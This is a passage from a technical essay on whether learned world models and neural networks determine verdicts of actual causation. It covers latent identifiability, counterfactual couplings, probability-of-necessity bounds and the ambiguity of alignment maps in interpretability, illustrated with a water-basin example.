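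LeJEPA's theorem also assumes that the encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are true latents. With too few outputs, the encoder kept only part of the state. For example, an encoder with four outputs for eight true latents recovered about half of the variance. If the missing part includes the backup flow, we can't hold that flow fixed in the model and may miss the preemption.

The effect of extra outputs depended on the mixing function. With one function, they stayed nearly constant until there were more than twice as many outputs as true latents. With another, they became nonlinear functions of latents that the encoder had already recovered. This could produce false verdicts like the one in Hall's railway example, where flipping the switch became a cause once two variables represented the same track. Researchers can detect extra outputs from the covariance matrix of the learned latents.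 If its eigenvalues are λᵢ, the quantity

(Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²

equalled the number of outputs in these tests until that number exceeded the number of true latents, and then fell below it.

Other theorems assume that different parts of an observation are independent once we know the latents. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*. In a chest X-ray, the latent is the state of a patient's lung cancer. The cancer may affect how deeply the patient breathes in, and breathing affects many regions of the image, so those regions remain related even among patients with the same cancer state. Li and colleagues bound the error that such violations cause. However, they define this error as the distance between the learned representation and some smooth invertible function of all the latents, and they leave approximate recovery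 of individual latents to future work. Even zero error would therefore not settle verdicts about preemption.

### Finite samples

Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove guarantees for a finite number of samples when both the mixing and the causal relations are linear. Their method uses environments in which one or more latents are held constant, and the learner does not need to know which latents these are. For every pair of latents, one environment must fix the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. About log d environments can be enough for d latents. The method does not assume faithfulness, so it remains valid when a backup exactly cancels the effect of the main pipe.

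The error in the estimated mixing shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. For the basin whose backup senses the flow in the main pipe, a model that learns B + cP instead of B gives the right verdict only if c is below the overflow level. If that level were 0.1 litres instead of 0.5, the mixing error would have to be five times smaller, which would take about 25 times as many samples. Under an earlier guarantee, in which the error shrinks with the fourth root of n, it would take about 625 times as many.

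Lee and colleagues also guarantee recovery of the exact causal graph, but only if the weakest causal effect is larger than a multiple of

√(d² log(pn)/n),

where p is the number of observed variables. Weaker effects may disappear from the graph. If one of them is the only link between an action and an outcome, the learned model will imply that the action was not a cause.

### A test on a real optical system

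Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a light tunnel, a box containing a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers, a camera and several sensors. The true variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. The researchers set all five according to each method's assumptions about causal structure, so the test concerned only the step from variables to measurements. They repeated it with a noiseless simulator to see whether the real optics made the task harder.

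The first method, by Simon Buchholz and co-authors, compares data from interventions on each variable. Gamella and colleagues scored it with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true variable with one learned latent and averages the correlations. The method scored 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones. On the real images, five runs that differed only in their random starting points also produced very different causal graphs, so a verdict based on one of these graphs could easily change with the starting point. Gamella and colleagues suspect that noise from the flickering light and the sensors caused the drop in score, since the method assumes noiseless mixing.

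The second method was CITRIS, which uses time order and a record of the interventions. The average R² between each variable and the latents assigned to it was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data, so real-world noise was not the main problem. The third method looks for variables shared by different kinds of measurement. It recovered the colours from the camera and light sensors, but not the polariser angles from the camera and angle sensors, even though the angle sensors measure the angles almost directly.

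A network trained with labels could recover all five variables from the images, so the images contained the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that better architectures or more data would have helped the second and third methods. Their test also predates the 2026 theorems on LeJEPA and DSReg. But it shows that a method with an identifiability theorem can fail on a simple physical system, even when researchers arrange the causal structure to suit the method.

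### What recovery scores measure

A high R² does not show that a verdict about preemption is correct, because rotating the latents leaves the score unchanged. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested R² and other common scores on artificial encoders with deliberately chosen errors. MCC can detect a rotation, but when the true variables were strongly correlated, it reached 0.97 for an encoder that mixed them. DCI disentanglement, which measures whether each latent helps to predict only one variable, was perfect even for an encoder that had lost nine of ten variables.

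Even when MCC works as intended, no fixed score is high enough for every verdict. In the controlled basin, the flows are uncorrelated, so a leftover rotation of t degrees gives an MCC of cos t (for t up to 45). The table shows the rotation at which the verdict changes from "yes" to "no" for different overflow levels.

| Basin overflows at | Verdict changes at | MCC at that rotation |
|---|---|---|
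| −0.3 | 30° | 0.87 |
| −0.54 | 13° | 0.975 |
| −0.59 | 5° | 0.996 |

On rendered images, DSReg's average correlations ranged from 0.92 to 0.96. If its only error in this basin were a rotation with a score in that range, the verdict would be correct in the first row but wrong in the other two.

These scores also average over ordinary test data, so they don't measure errors in contingencies missing from those data. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) proposes T-MEX, a score that tests whether a representation suits a particular causal question, such as estimating the effect of a treatment from videos of animals. A similar test for preemption would need examples of the relevant contingency. For the basin, we could plug the backup pipe, shut the valve, encode the resulting image, and compare the encoding with the latent state the model uses for that contingency. A large difference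 would show that holding the latent fixed does not correspond to disabling the backup.

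## Why correct variables still leave counterfactuals open

A world model that has exactly the right variables and perfectly predicts the effect of every possible action may still give the wrong verdict about a particular case. To decide whether the agent caused this morning's overflow, we need to know what would have happened if it had acted differently under the same disturbances. Predictions give only how often each outcome follows each action, not which outcome the other action would have produced this morning. The way outcomes under different actions are matched in each case is called the coupling, and two models can make identical predictions with different couplings.

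### The causal hierarchy

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, divide causal questions into three layers:

| Layer | Example | Typical quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? | P(y given x) |
| Intervention | Will aspirin cure my headache? | P(Yₓ = y) |
| Counterfactual | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | P(Yₓ = y and Yₓ′ = y′) |

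Here Yₓ is the value that Y would take if someone set X to x. The second layer includes the probability that a patient recovers if treated and the probability of recovery if untreated. Only the third layer includes the probability that the same patient would recover if treated and die if untreated.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the gap with a randomised trial in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so the treatment appears to do nothing. Patient S took the treatment and died. The table shows two models of the patients, each with two equally common types of patient.

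| Patient type | Model 1, treated | Model 1, untreated | Model 2, treated | Model 2, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | Dies | Dies | Dies | Recovers |
| U = 1 | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Dies |

Since S was treated and died, S has U = 0 in both models. S would have died anyway in model 1, but the treatment killed S in model 2. A larger trial would not show which model is right, because both predict a recovery rate of 50% in each group. We would have to see the same patient both treated and untreated, but as *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) points out, we can't re-run an experiment on people who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it.

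Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this situation is typical. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that for almost all structural causal models with finitely many possible values and no causal loops, complete knowledge of one layer does not determine the layer above. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. To show that interventions do not determine counterfactuals, they take two settings of the noise under which some variable would respond differently, and swap the two responses with a small probability. This changes how often certain combinations of responses occur, but not how often each response occurs.

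The theorem implies only that at least one counterfactual question stays open. It also has exceptions. For example, if Y always equals X, an experiment that sets X reveals everything about Y, including what Y would have been in any particular case.

### Two world models with the same predictions

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives a similar example for continuous outcomes. Let U be a hidden disturbance distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Under action a, the outcome is U. Under action a′, the outcome is U in one model and 1 − U in the other. Both models give a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 for the outcome of each action, so they make the same predictions.

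Now suppose that an outcome of 0.5 or more counts as a success, and that the agent took action a and got 0.8.

| Model | Outcome under a | Outcome under a′ | Did a make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U under a′ | 0.8 | 0.8 (success) | No |
| 1 − U under a′ | 0.8 | 0.2 (failure) | Yes |

Even the exact distribution of outcomes for each action, combined with the observed outcome of 0.8, does not determine whether the counterfactual outcome is 0.8 or 0.2. The estimate that minimises worst-case squared error is 0.5, the same as it would be without the observation.

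A calculation from the definitions shows that the basin has the same problem even when we know that the pipe flows are the right variables. Suppose that the disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.3 litres. One morning the agent opens the valve and 1 litre comes through the main pipe. The backup pipe should be dry, but it lets through 0.6 litres. There are at least two possible explanations:

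- **Pressure.** High water pressure adds 0.6 litres to the backup flow whether the backup is open or closed.
- **Grit.** A piece of grit holds the closed backup ajar, which lets 0.6 litres past. If the backup had opened, the grit would have blocked 0.6 litres.

In the pressure model, B is always 1 − A + N₂. In the grit model, B is N₂ when the valve is open and 1 − N₂ when it is shut. N₂ is as likely to be positive as negative, so B has the same distribution in both models for each position of the valve. Plugging the pipes would not distinguish the models either.

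| | Pressure | Grit |
|---|---|---|
| Backup flow if the agent had left the valve shut | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Would the basin have overflowed (0.5 litres or more)? | Yes | No |
| Did opening the valve cause the overflow? | No | Yes |

In the pressure model, holding the backup flow at its actual value of 0.6 litres doesn't change the verdict, because that is enough to fill the basin. In the grit model, opening the valve is a but-for cause. Once the context is fixed, no invertible recoding of the latents changes but-for dependence, but these two models differ in what would have happened in the same context under the other action.

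### Relabelling the noise for each action

*Counterfactual World Models* proves a theorem that describes this freedom in general. Suppose that a model draws noise ε from a fixed distribution and computes the outcome as

y = Tₐ(ε),

where Tₐ is an invertible function for each action a. To answer a counterfactual question, the model infers the noise from the observed outcome and reuses it under the other action:

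y′ = Tₐ′(Tₐ⁻¹(y)).

Now choose, for each action, an invertible function Gₐ that leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged. If the noise is Gaussian with mean zero, for example, Gₐ could reverse its sign. Replace Tₐ(ε) with Tₐ(Gₐ(ε)). The distribution of outcomes under every action stays the same, but the counterfactual answer becomes

y′ = Tₐ′(Gₐ′(Gₐ⁻¹(Tₐ⁻¹(y)))).

If Gₐ and Gₐ′ are the same function, they cancel. The relabelling that Chen and Du studied is therefore harmless, because it applies one new set of labels throughout. If Gₐ and Gₐ′ differ, the counterfactual answer generally changes. The theorem's converse is that any two invertible models with the same noise distribution and predictions differ only by a relabelling.

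In the block example from the start, D = P + U, and a push of 1 and a gust of 2 moved the block 3 centimetres. A second model could reverse the sign of the gust whenever the agent does not push, so that D = −U when P = 0. If gusts are symmetric around zero, the two models assign the same probability to every movement, both with a push and without one. But in this case the second model implies that without the push the block would have moved 2 centimetres the other way, so the push made a difference of 5 centimetres instead of 1.

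The relabelling can be gradual. If the noise consists of two independent standard Gaussians, the relabelling can rotate the pair by an angle proportional to the action. The model then changes smoothly with the action, and its predictions are still exactly the same as before.

This matters for generative world models, which turn random noise into video or latent states. Such a model can give a definite counterfactual answer by inferring the noise behind a recording and reusing it under another action, which resembles the abduction step in a structural causal model. The data do not support that answer, even if the model's likelihood is perfect, because training only fits the distribution of outcomes for each action. It does not ensure that the same noise value represents the same gust under two different actions. A larger model would have the same problem. *A Definition and Roadmap for World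 Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the assumptions that would settle the answer as structural commitments that scale does not supply.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

The simplest case is a deterministic world, where the state and the action fully determine the outcome. There is then no noise to relabel, and an accurate prediction for the other action is also the counterfactual answer. This holds only if the model's input includes the complete state. If the camera does not show the water pressure, for example, the pressure acts as noise.

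The disturbance may instead add the same amount to the outcome under every action, as in D = P + U. We can then calculate that amount from the observed outcome and add it to the prediction for the other action.

Rank preservation is a weaker assumption for a single numerical outcome. It holds if a higher value of one hidden disturbance always means a higher outcome, whatever the action. An event then keeps its percentile under a different action. For example, suppose a robot throws a ball between 0 and 10 metres with one grip and between 0 and 20 metres with another, with all distances equally likely. A throw of 8 metres with the first grip is at the 80th percentile, so it would have gone 16 metres with the second. In the basin, high pressure preserves the rank of the backup flow, while grit reverses it.

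Recordings can sometimes refute these assumptions. For example, the distances are more spread out with one grip than with the other, so the two grips can't differ only by an added constant. But recordings can never confirm additivity or rank preservation, because a relabelled model without the property would fit them equally well.

Chen and Du extend the analysis from one outcome to a whole causal model. They call two models exogenously isomorphic if they differ only in how they label each variable's noise, and the relabeling is the same under every action. Such models agree on every counterfactual. One class they study is bijective models, in which the values of all the variables determine all the noise terms. To agree on every counterfactual, two bijective models must also have the same counterfactual transport, the map from what happened to what would have happened. For example, U and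 1 − U are both invertible functions of the noise U, but they give opposite answers to counterfactual questions.

Chen and Du show how to guarantee this for triangular monotonic models, in which the variables have a causal order and each one either always increases or always decreases as its own noise term rises. This is like assuming rank preservation for each variable in turn. By a standard result, a known causal graph, independent noise terms and observational data determine the effects of all interventions. With monotonicity, they also determine all counterfactuals. If we have observed all the variables in a case, every model that meets these conditions and fits the data then implies the same context and the same verdict under Halpern's definition.

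The most direct remedy is to observe the same event under two actions. In a simulator, one can do this by restoring the state and replaying the same disturbance with the other action. In the real world, one can sometimes try both actions while a disturbance, such as a constant motor fault, persists.

### The residual rule

*Counterfactual World Models* applies the additive assumption to learned latents. Let μ(z, a) be an ordinary world model's prediction of the next state. After the agent takes action aₜ and the state becomes zₜ₊₁, the estimate for another action a′ is

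ẑₜ₊₁(a′) = zₜ₊₁ + μ(zₜ, a′) − μ(zₜ, aₜ).

Suppose a boat usually travels 10 metres in whichever direction it heads. It heads north and ends up 10 metres north and 3 metres west of where it started. Under the rule, the 3 metres are due to a current. If the boat had headed east in the same current, it would have ended up 7 metres east.

The rule needs no extra training. It also avoids the error in the formula from *DWM*, which counted the effects of random gusts as the agent's. The rule estimates an action's effect, compared with doing nothing, as the difference between two predictions, so the gust cancels out.

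The rule is exact if the effect of switching actions doesn't depend on the disturbance. Otherwise, its error in a particular case is the average effect minus the effect in that case, so its mean squared error is the variance of the effect across disturbances.

This variance is small in many physical systems if the time between states is short. Over a duration h, suppose that the next state is

z + h·v(z, a) + h·w(z, ε) + R,

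where v is the push from the action, w is the push from the disturbance, and the remainder R has a root-mean-square size of at most Ch² for some constant C. The root-mean-square error of the rule is then at most 2Ch².

In the boat example, the heading changes the effect of the current only by taking the boat to a place where the current is different. The distance between the two possible places is proportional to h, and so is the time for which the currents there act on the boat, so the heading changes the current's effect by an amount proportional to h². The current's total effect is proportional to h, which makes the relative change proportional to h. Variance depends on the square of this change, so if the disturbance has a clear effect on the outcome, the share of the resulting variance that the rule leaves unexplained is proportional to h². For short enough transitions, halving the duration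 cuts this share to about a quarter. No method that uses only ordinary recordings and the observed outcome can guarantee a faster rate.

The paper tests the rule on simulators, which can replay the same state and disturbance under other actions. An existing image encoder turned each frame into latents. A predictor learned from about 8,000 recorded episodes per environment, none of which showed the same event under two actions. A separate network, trained with labels, estimated physical quantities such as joint angles from the latents, and the rule used these estimates. The table shows how much of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes each method explained for a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm and a system that carries a glass of water.

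| Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Repeating the observed outcome for every action | 7–44% |
| Learned world model without the observed outcome | 38–46% |
| True simulator and full state, averaging over disturbances | 49–51% |
| Learned world model with the residual rule | 86–96% |

A mediocre model that used the observed outcome therefore did much better than a perfect simulator that ignored it. When the researchers replaced the observed outcome with one from a different disturbance, explained variance fell to 6% or less. Without the labelled readout, the rule explained 73–94% of the variance. In a fifth environment, an underwater vehicle, reaching 90–94% took sixteen times as much data.

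The estimates also helped identify which action would have reached a goal. Given the outcome of one attempt, the rule found a successful action in 35–69% of cases, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but not the outcome. The disturbances were all simulated offsets, such as an error in a motor's target position, which suit the additive assumption.

### Faulty motors, contacts and unsuitable coordinates

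The rule fails when the disturbance multiplies the action. Suppose that a worn motor delivers 50% of each command, while motors of this type deliver 75% on average. A command of 2 moves the robot by 1, although the prediction was 1.5. For a command of −2, the prediction is −1.5, so the rule gives

1 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −2.

The correct answer is −1. The rule's error is 1, twice the error from ignoring the outcome. Rank preservation also fails, because a stronger motor moves further forward on one command and further back on the other, as with U and 1 − U.

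On the robot hand, a fault of this kind reduced the variance explained to 11% or less, compared with 41–42% for the same world model without the outcome. Recordings can reveal some of these faults because larger commands produce more widely spread results, but commands of 2 and −2 alone are not enough, since their results are equally spread.

Contact causes similar failures. In Push-T, a small disturbance can determine whether the pusher touches the block. Even with exact average predictions from the simulator, the rule explained only 6% of the variance in one of the block's velocities, and for the other two it did worse than guessing the average. Predictions that ignored the outcome explained 20–39%. This seriously limits attribution, because questions about what an agent broke or knocked over usually involve contact.

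The rule's accuracy also depends on the choice of coordinates. For the underwater vehicle, the rule was exact when the coordinate was the sine of the pitch angle. It did worse than ignoring the outcome when the coordinate was the cosine, which is the same whether the vehicle tilts up or down by a given angle. Raw pixels were also unsuitable.

The identifiability results from earlier sections differ in whether they guarantee that additivity is preserved. Component-wise recovery allows an unknown rescaling of each variable, and a nonlinear rescaling can destroy additivity. For example, if a latent stores the exponential of a position, a current that adds a metre to the position multiplies the latent rather than adding to it. An increasing rescaling preserves ranks, so rank preservation is the safer assumption in that case. A rotation preserves additivity, which can be checked by applying Q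 to every term in the residual rule. In the controlled world models that recover the state up to a rotation, the rule therefore gives the same but-for verdict whatever the rotation, although verdicts about preemption can still change.

### Bounds on the probability of necessity

Without any assumption about the coupling, experiments can still limit how often an action made the difference. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity (PN), which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both in fact occurred. Let p be the success rate with the action and q the success rate without it. If nothing hidden influences both the choice of action and the outcome, then

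max(0, p − q)/p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q)/p.

In 100 cases with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the action succeeds in 90 and the alternative would have succeeded in 50. Of the 90 successes, at least 40 would have been failures under the alternative, because it succeeds only 50 times, and at most 50 would have been, because it fails only 50 times. PN therefore lies between 40/90 and 50/90.

| Success rate with the action | Success rate without it | Bounds on PN |
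|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.89 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

These are the narrowest bounds possible without further assumptions. The last row describes the example with U and 1 − U, where PN is 0 in one model and 1 in the other.

Under monotonicity, the assumption that the action never turns a success into a failure, PN equals the lower bound, which is 0.44 in the middle row. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) warns that this assumption may not hold in practice. Courts have often asked instead whether an exposure more than doubles the risk of harm. Tian and Pearl show that if it does, PN is above one half, so the test is a cautious version of the "more probable than not" standard. With rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the ratio is 1.8, and without monotonicity the data don't show whether PN is above or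 below one half.

An agent's own choices can narrow the bounds if the agent sees something that the recordings leave out. Suppose an agent chooses action a in 50 of 100 cases and a′ in the other 50, and succeeds in 40 of each. When researchers choose the actions at random, each action succeeds only half the time. If the agent had been made to take a′ in all 100 cases, it would have succeeded about 50 times instead of 80. The cases where it already chose a′ would not have changed, so at least 30 of its 40 successes with a would have been lost. Tian and Pearl's general formula therefore gives a PN between 0.75 and 1, while the experiment alone gives bounds of 0 and 1. Knowing some of the causal structure can also narrow the bounds, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows.

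PN measures but-for dependence, so it does not count preempting causes that lack it. Every but-for cause is an actual cause, so the lower bound on PN is also a lower bound on the probability of actual causation, but the upper bound on PN is not an upper bound on that probability. For example, the original basin with disturbances of 0.1 litres overflows about 99.98% of the time whether the valve is open or shut. PN is therefore at most about 0.0002, although opening the valve is almost always an actual cause if there is a real backup.

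The same counting argument applies to a contingency. If engineers shut the valve and plug the backup, and the basin overflows less than once in a million trials, then on nearly all the mornings when the agent opened the valve and the basin overflowed, it would not have overflowed with the valve shut and the backup plugged, whatever the coupling. Plugging the backup sets its flow to zero, whereas AC2 holds it at its actual value, but with disturbances this small the difference rarely matters. Not knowing the coupling therefore makes little practical difference to the verdict in this case, provided that someone has run the trials with the backup plugged.

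## Reading causal variables off a trained network

Trials with a plugged backup are hard to run on a real basin, but similar ones are easy to run inside a trained network. We can read every weight, rerun the network on the same input, and change any activation (the number a neuron outputs) while leaving the others alone. If the network uses no random numbers, rerunning it with a changed activation shows exactly what it would have computed, so we don't need to assume a coupling between the original run and the changed one.

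We might therefore expect a single answer to which variables a network uses, but whether its latents match the world's variables is a separate question. For example, a world model might compute with the total flow into the basin and the difference between the flows, even though there is a real backup pipe behind the wall. We would then be right that the network uses the total and the difference, but a verdict based on them would be wrong about the basin.

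### Alignment maps and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network implements a simpler algorithm. It treats both as causal models and checks whether interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same results as corresponding interventions on the network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or both differ, and "no" otherwise. Two diamonds and two smiling faces get a "yes", while two diamonds and one smiling and one frowning face get a "no". An obvious algorithm computes S₁, whether the first pair matches, and S₂, whether the second pair matches, and then checks whether S₁ equals S₂.

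In a small network they built by hand, the objects are numbers, and two of the neurons compute

max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Both neurons are zero exactly when the first two objects match, so together they can represent S₁. To test this with an interchange intervention, we run the network on a base input and a source input, copy the two neurons' activations from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. Suppose both pairs match in the base input, but the first pair does not match in the source input. The algorithm's answer changes from "yes" to "no" when we copy S₁, so the network's answer should change too. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

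Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function φ that translates a layer's activations h into latents. They replace some of the latents with those from the source run and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains φ to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on the pairs task, this method found a rotation of the activations that matched the algorithm, although no grouping of neurons did.

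### What unrestricted alignment maps allow

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, nearly any network matches any algorithm for the same task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
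- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly weak. For example, the paper proves that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely meet the second assumption before training, if activations are exact real numbers.

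The proof relies on activations that no input produces. Nearly all possible activations are of this kind, because there are uncountably many of them but only countably many inputs. For example, if a layer has two neurons and we number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can choose φ so that input n gives the latents (n, n). Each latent alone then identifies the input, so the first can represent the algorithm's variable and the second is spare.

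If we copy the first latent from input 3 into the run on input 1, we get (3, 1). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which activations φ⁻¹ turns it into. The two numbers identify the source and base inputs, so we can work out what the algorithm would output. We then pick unused activations that make the network output the same thing. After we do this for every combination, the network passes every interchange test, whatever it computes. For algorithms with several steps, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

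Verdicts about preemption often depend on states that no input would produce. An unrestricted alignment map can assign any result to such a state, so it can determine the verdict.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training would find such a map, which the theorem does not show. On the pairs task, accuracy with linear maps fell substantially in the network's third layer, which would suggest that the two comparisons are hard to manipulate separately there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was above 80% even for a network with random weights.

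They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With nonlinear alignment maps, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% accuracy. These models cannot do the task, so they do not even meet the theorem's last assumption, and the accuracy came from the alignment map.

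In the experiments, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were missing from the training sentences. On the pairs task, the nonlinear maps reached only about 50% for an algorithm that starts by copying the first object, probably because the maps were too small. Linear maps behaved more as hoped, since their accuracy in the largest Pythia model rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

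### Many algorithms in one small network

Ambiguity has sources other than complicated alignment maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to be searched exhaustively for explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85, with an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, with some for each algorithm.

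The median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four functions. These are toy networks, but the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

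Having many explanations of a network can matter a great deal for actual causation, because two algorithms that always give the same output can disagree about what caused it. Méloux and colleagues point out that it may not matter if we only want to predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

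### The case for linear maps

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute its significance. In their view, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted alignment maps. They would permit any map, because even a very contrived one lets us control the network by changing its activations to produce the effect the algorithm predicts. But they do not think every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour.

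A good explanation, they argue, should help us predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child solves the pairs task by comparing two comparisons, we would expect her to solve it with up and down arrows too. An alignment map fitted to a fixed list of inputs gives us no reason to expect similar generalization. The failure on unseen names in the Pythia experiment supports this reply.

The linear representation hypothesis is a reason to prefer linear maps. It holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations, such as single directions. Later layers can easily read information in this form, since they begin by computing weighted sums. Geiger and colleagues cite studies that found variables encoded this way for arithmetic, game playing and syntax. They also describe an experiment in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how well a model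 would perform on new versions of a task.

Some small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences are exceptions to the hypothesis. They store a symbol's position in the size of an activation, and a linear map cannot separate it out. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model with a nonlinear encoding of a causal variable, but they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

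### Rotations inside a known network

The theorem on unrestricted maps does not apply to linear maps. But rotations are linear, and rotating the latents changed the verdict on the basin. The following example, derived from the definitions, shows that the verdict can change in the same way even when we know every weight.

A network receives signals A and B from two smoke sensors, each 1 if the sensor detects smoke and 0 otherwise. It has two hidden neurons,

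h₁ = A, h₂ = max(0, B − A),

and it sounds an alarm if h₁ + h₂ is at least 0.5. The alarm therefore sounds whenever at least one sensor detects smoke. Suppose that both do. Did the signal from sensor A cause the alarm?

| Case | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A = 0, h₂ held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| A = 0, h₁ − h₂ held at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

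If the variables are the neurons, the signal from A is a cause of the alarm, because the alarm stays silent when A is 0 and we hold h₂ at 0. This is the rock-throwing example again, with h₂ as the backup. If we instead rotate the activations by 45 degrees, the latents are proportional to h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. The alarm depends only on the sum, which is 1 whether or not A detects smoke, even if we hold the difference fixed. With these latents, the signal from A is therefore not a cause of the alarm.

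Both descriptions have perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. If we copy the sum from another run, for instance, the alarm sounds exactly when at least one sensor detected smoke in that run. Testing new inputs does not help us choose between the descriptions, because the rotation is exact for all activations. Requiring explanations to generalise rules out contrived maps, but not this one.

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that a recoding preserves every abstraction in which each concept has its own block of latents if it changes coordinates only within blocks and then reorders the blocks. Any other recoding may preserve the abstraction we care about, but it breaks at least one. For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are binary and we replace X₁ with Y₁ = X₁ XOR X₂. Setting X₁ to 0 now means setting Y₁ to whatever value X₂ has, rather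 than to a fixed value. The result agrees with the earlier finding that component-wise and block-wise changes of variables preserve verdicts.

Linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that matches verbs to subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The neuron records the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", but has no connections to later layers, so it cannot affect the output. Suppose the alignment map uses a latent halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Copying the latent from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises the gender neuron by 1 and also moves the activations by 1 in the plural direction. If that is far enough, "is" becomes "are", and it looks as though the model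 uses the subject's gender to choose between them.

The researchers call such a variable a parasite feature. They found them in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a faithful variable must pass interchange tests, but that passing them is not enough. A verdict based on a parasite feature would name as a cause a variable that plays no part in the network's normal operation.

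### Verdicts over single neurons

We could avoid choosing an alignment map by using the neurons themselves as variables. The weights then give one equation per neuron, and the input fixes every value. Halpern's definition therefore gives a single verdict in this model. For the alarm network, the verdict is that the signal from A caused the alarm.

However, this verdict depends on how the network is built. Another network could compute A + B in a single hidden neuron and sound the alarm if the result is at least 0.5. It would behave identically, but the signal from A alone would not be a cause. Retraining a network can therefore change the verdict even when its behaviour stays the same. In a model like LeWorldModel, the latents may also be an arbitrary rotation of the variables we want.

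Verdicts about neurons also aren't, by themselves, verdicts about cups, knives or people. "Neuron 212 caused the model to predict an overflow" can be true and determinate, but to conclude that the backup pipe was involved, we need to know what neuron 212 represents. That requires an alignment map, which brings back the choice we were trying to avoid. Inputs and outputs are easier because we already know what they mean. For example, we could establish that certain pixels caused a driving model to output "brake". But this is a claim about the model's computation, and we can't infer from it what caused anything on the road.

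### Feature dictionaries from different seeds

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to choose variables. They learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximate each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the features, and most of the weights zᵢ are zero. Nobody has to propose an algorithm first. If the features were the variables that the network really uses, we would expect autoencoders with different random seeds to find the same ones.

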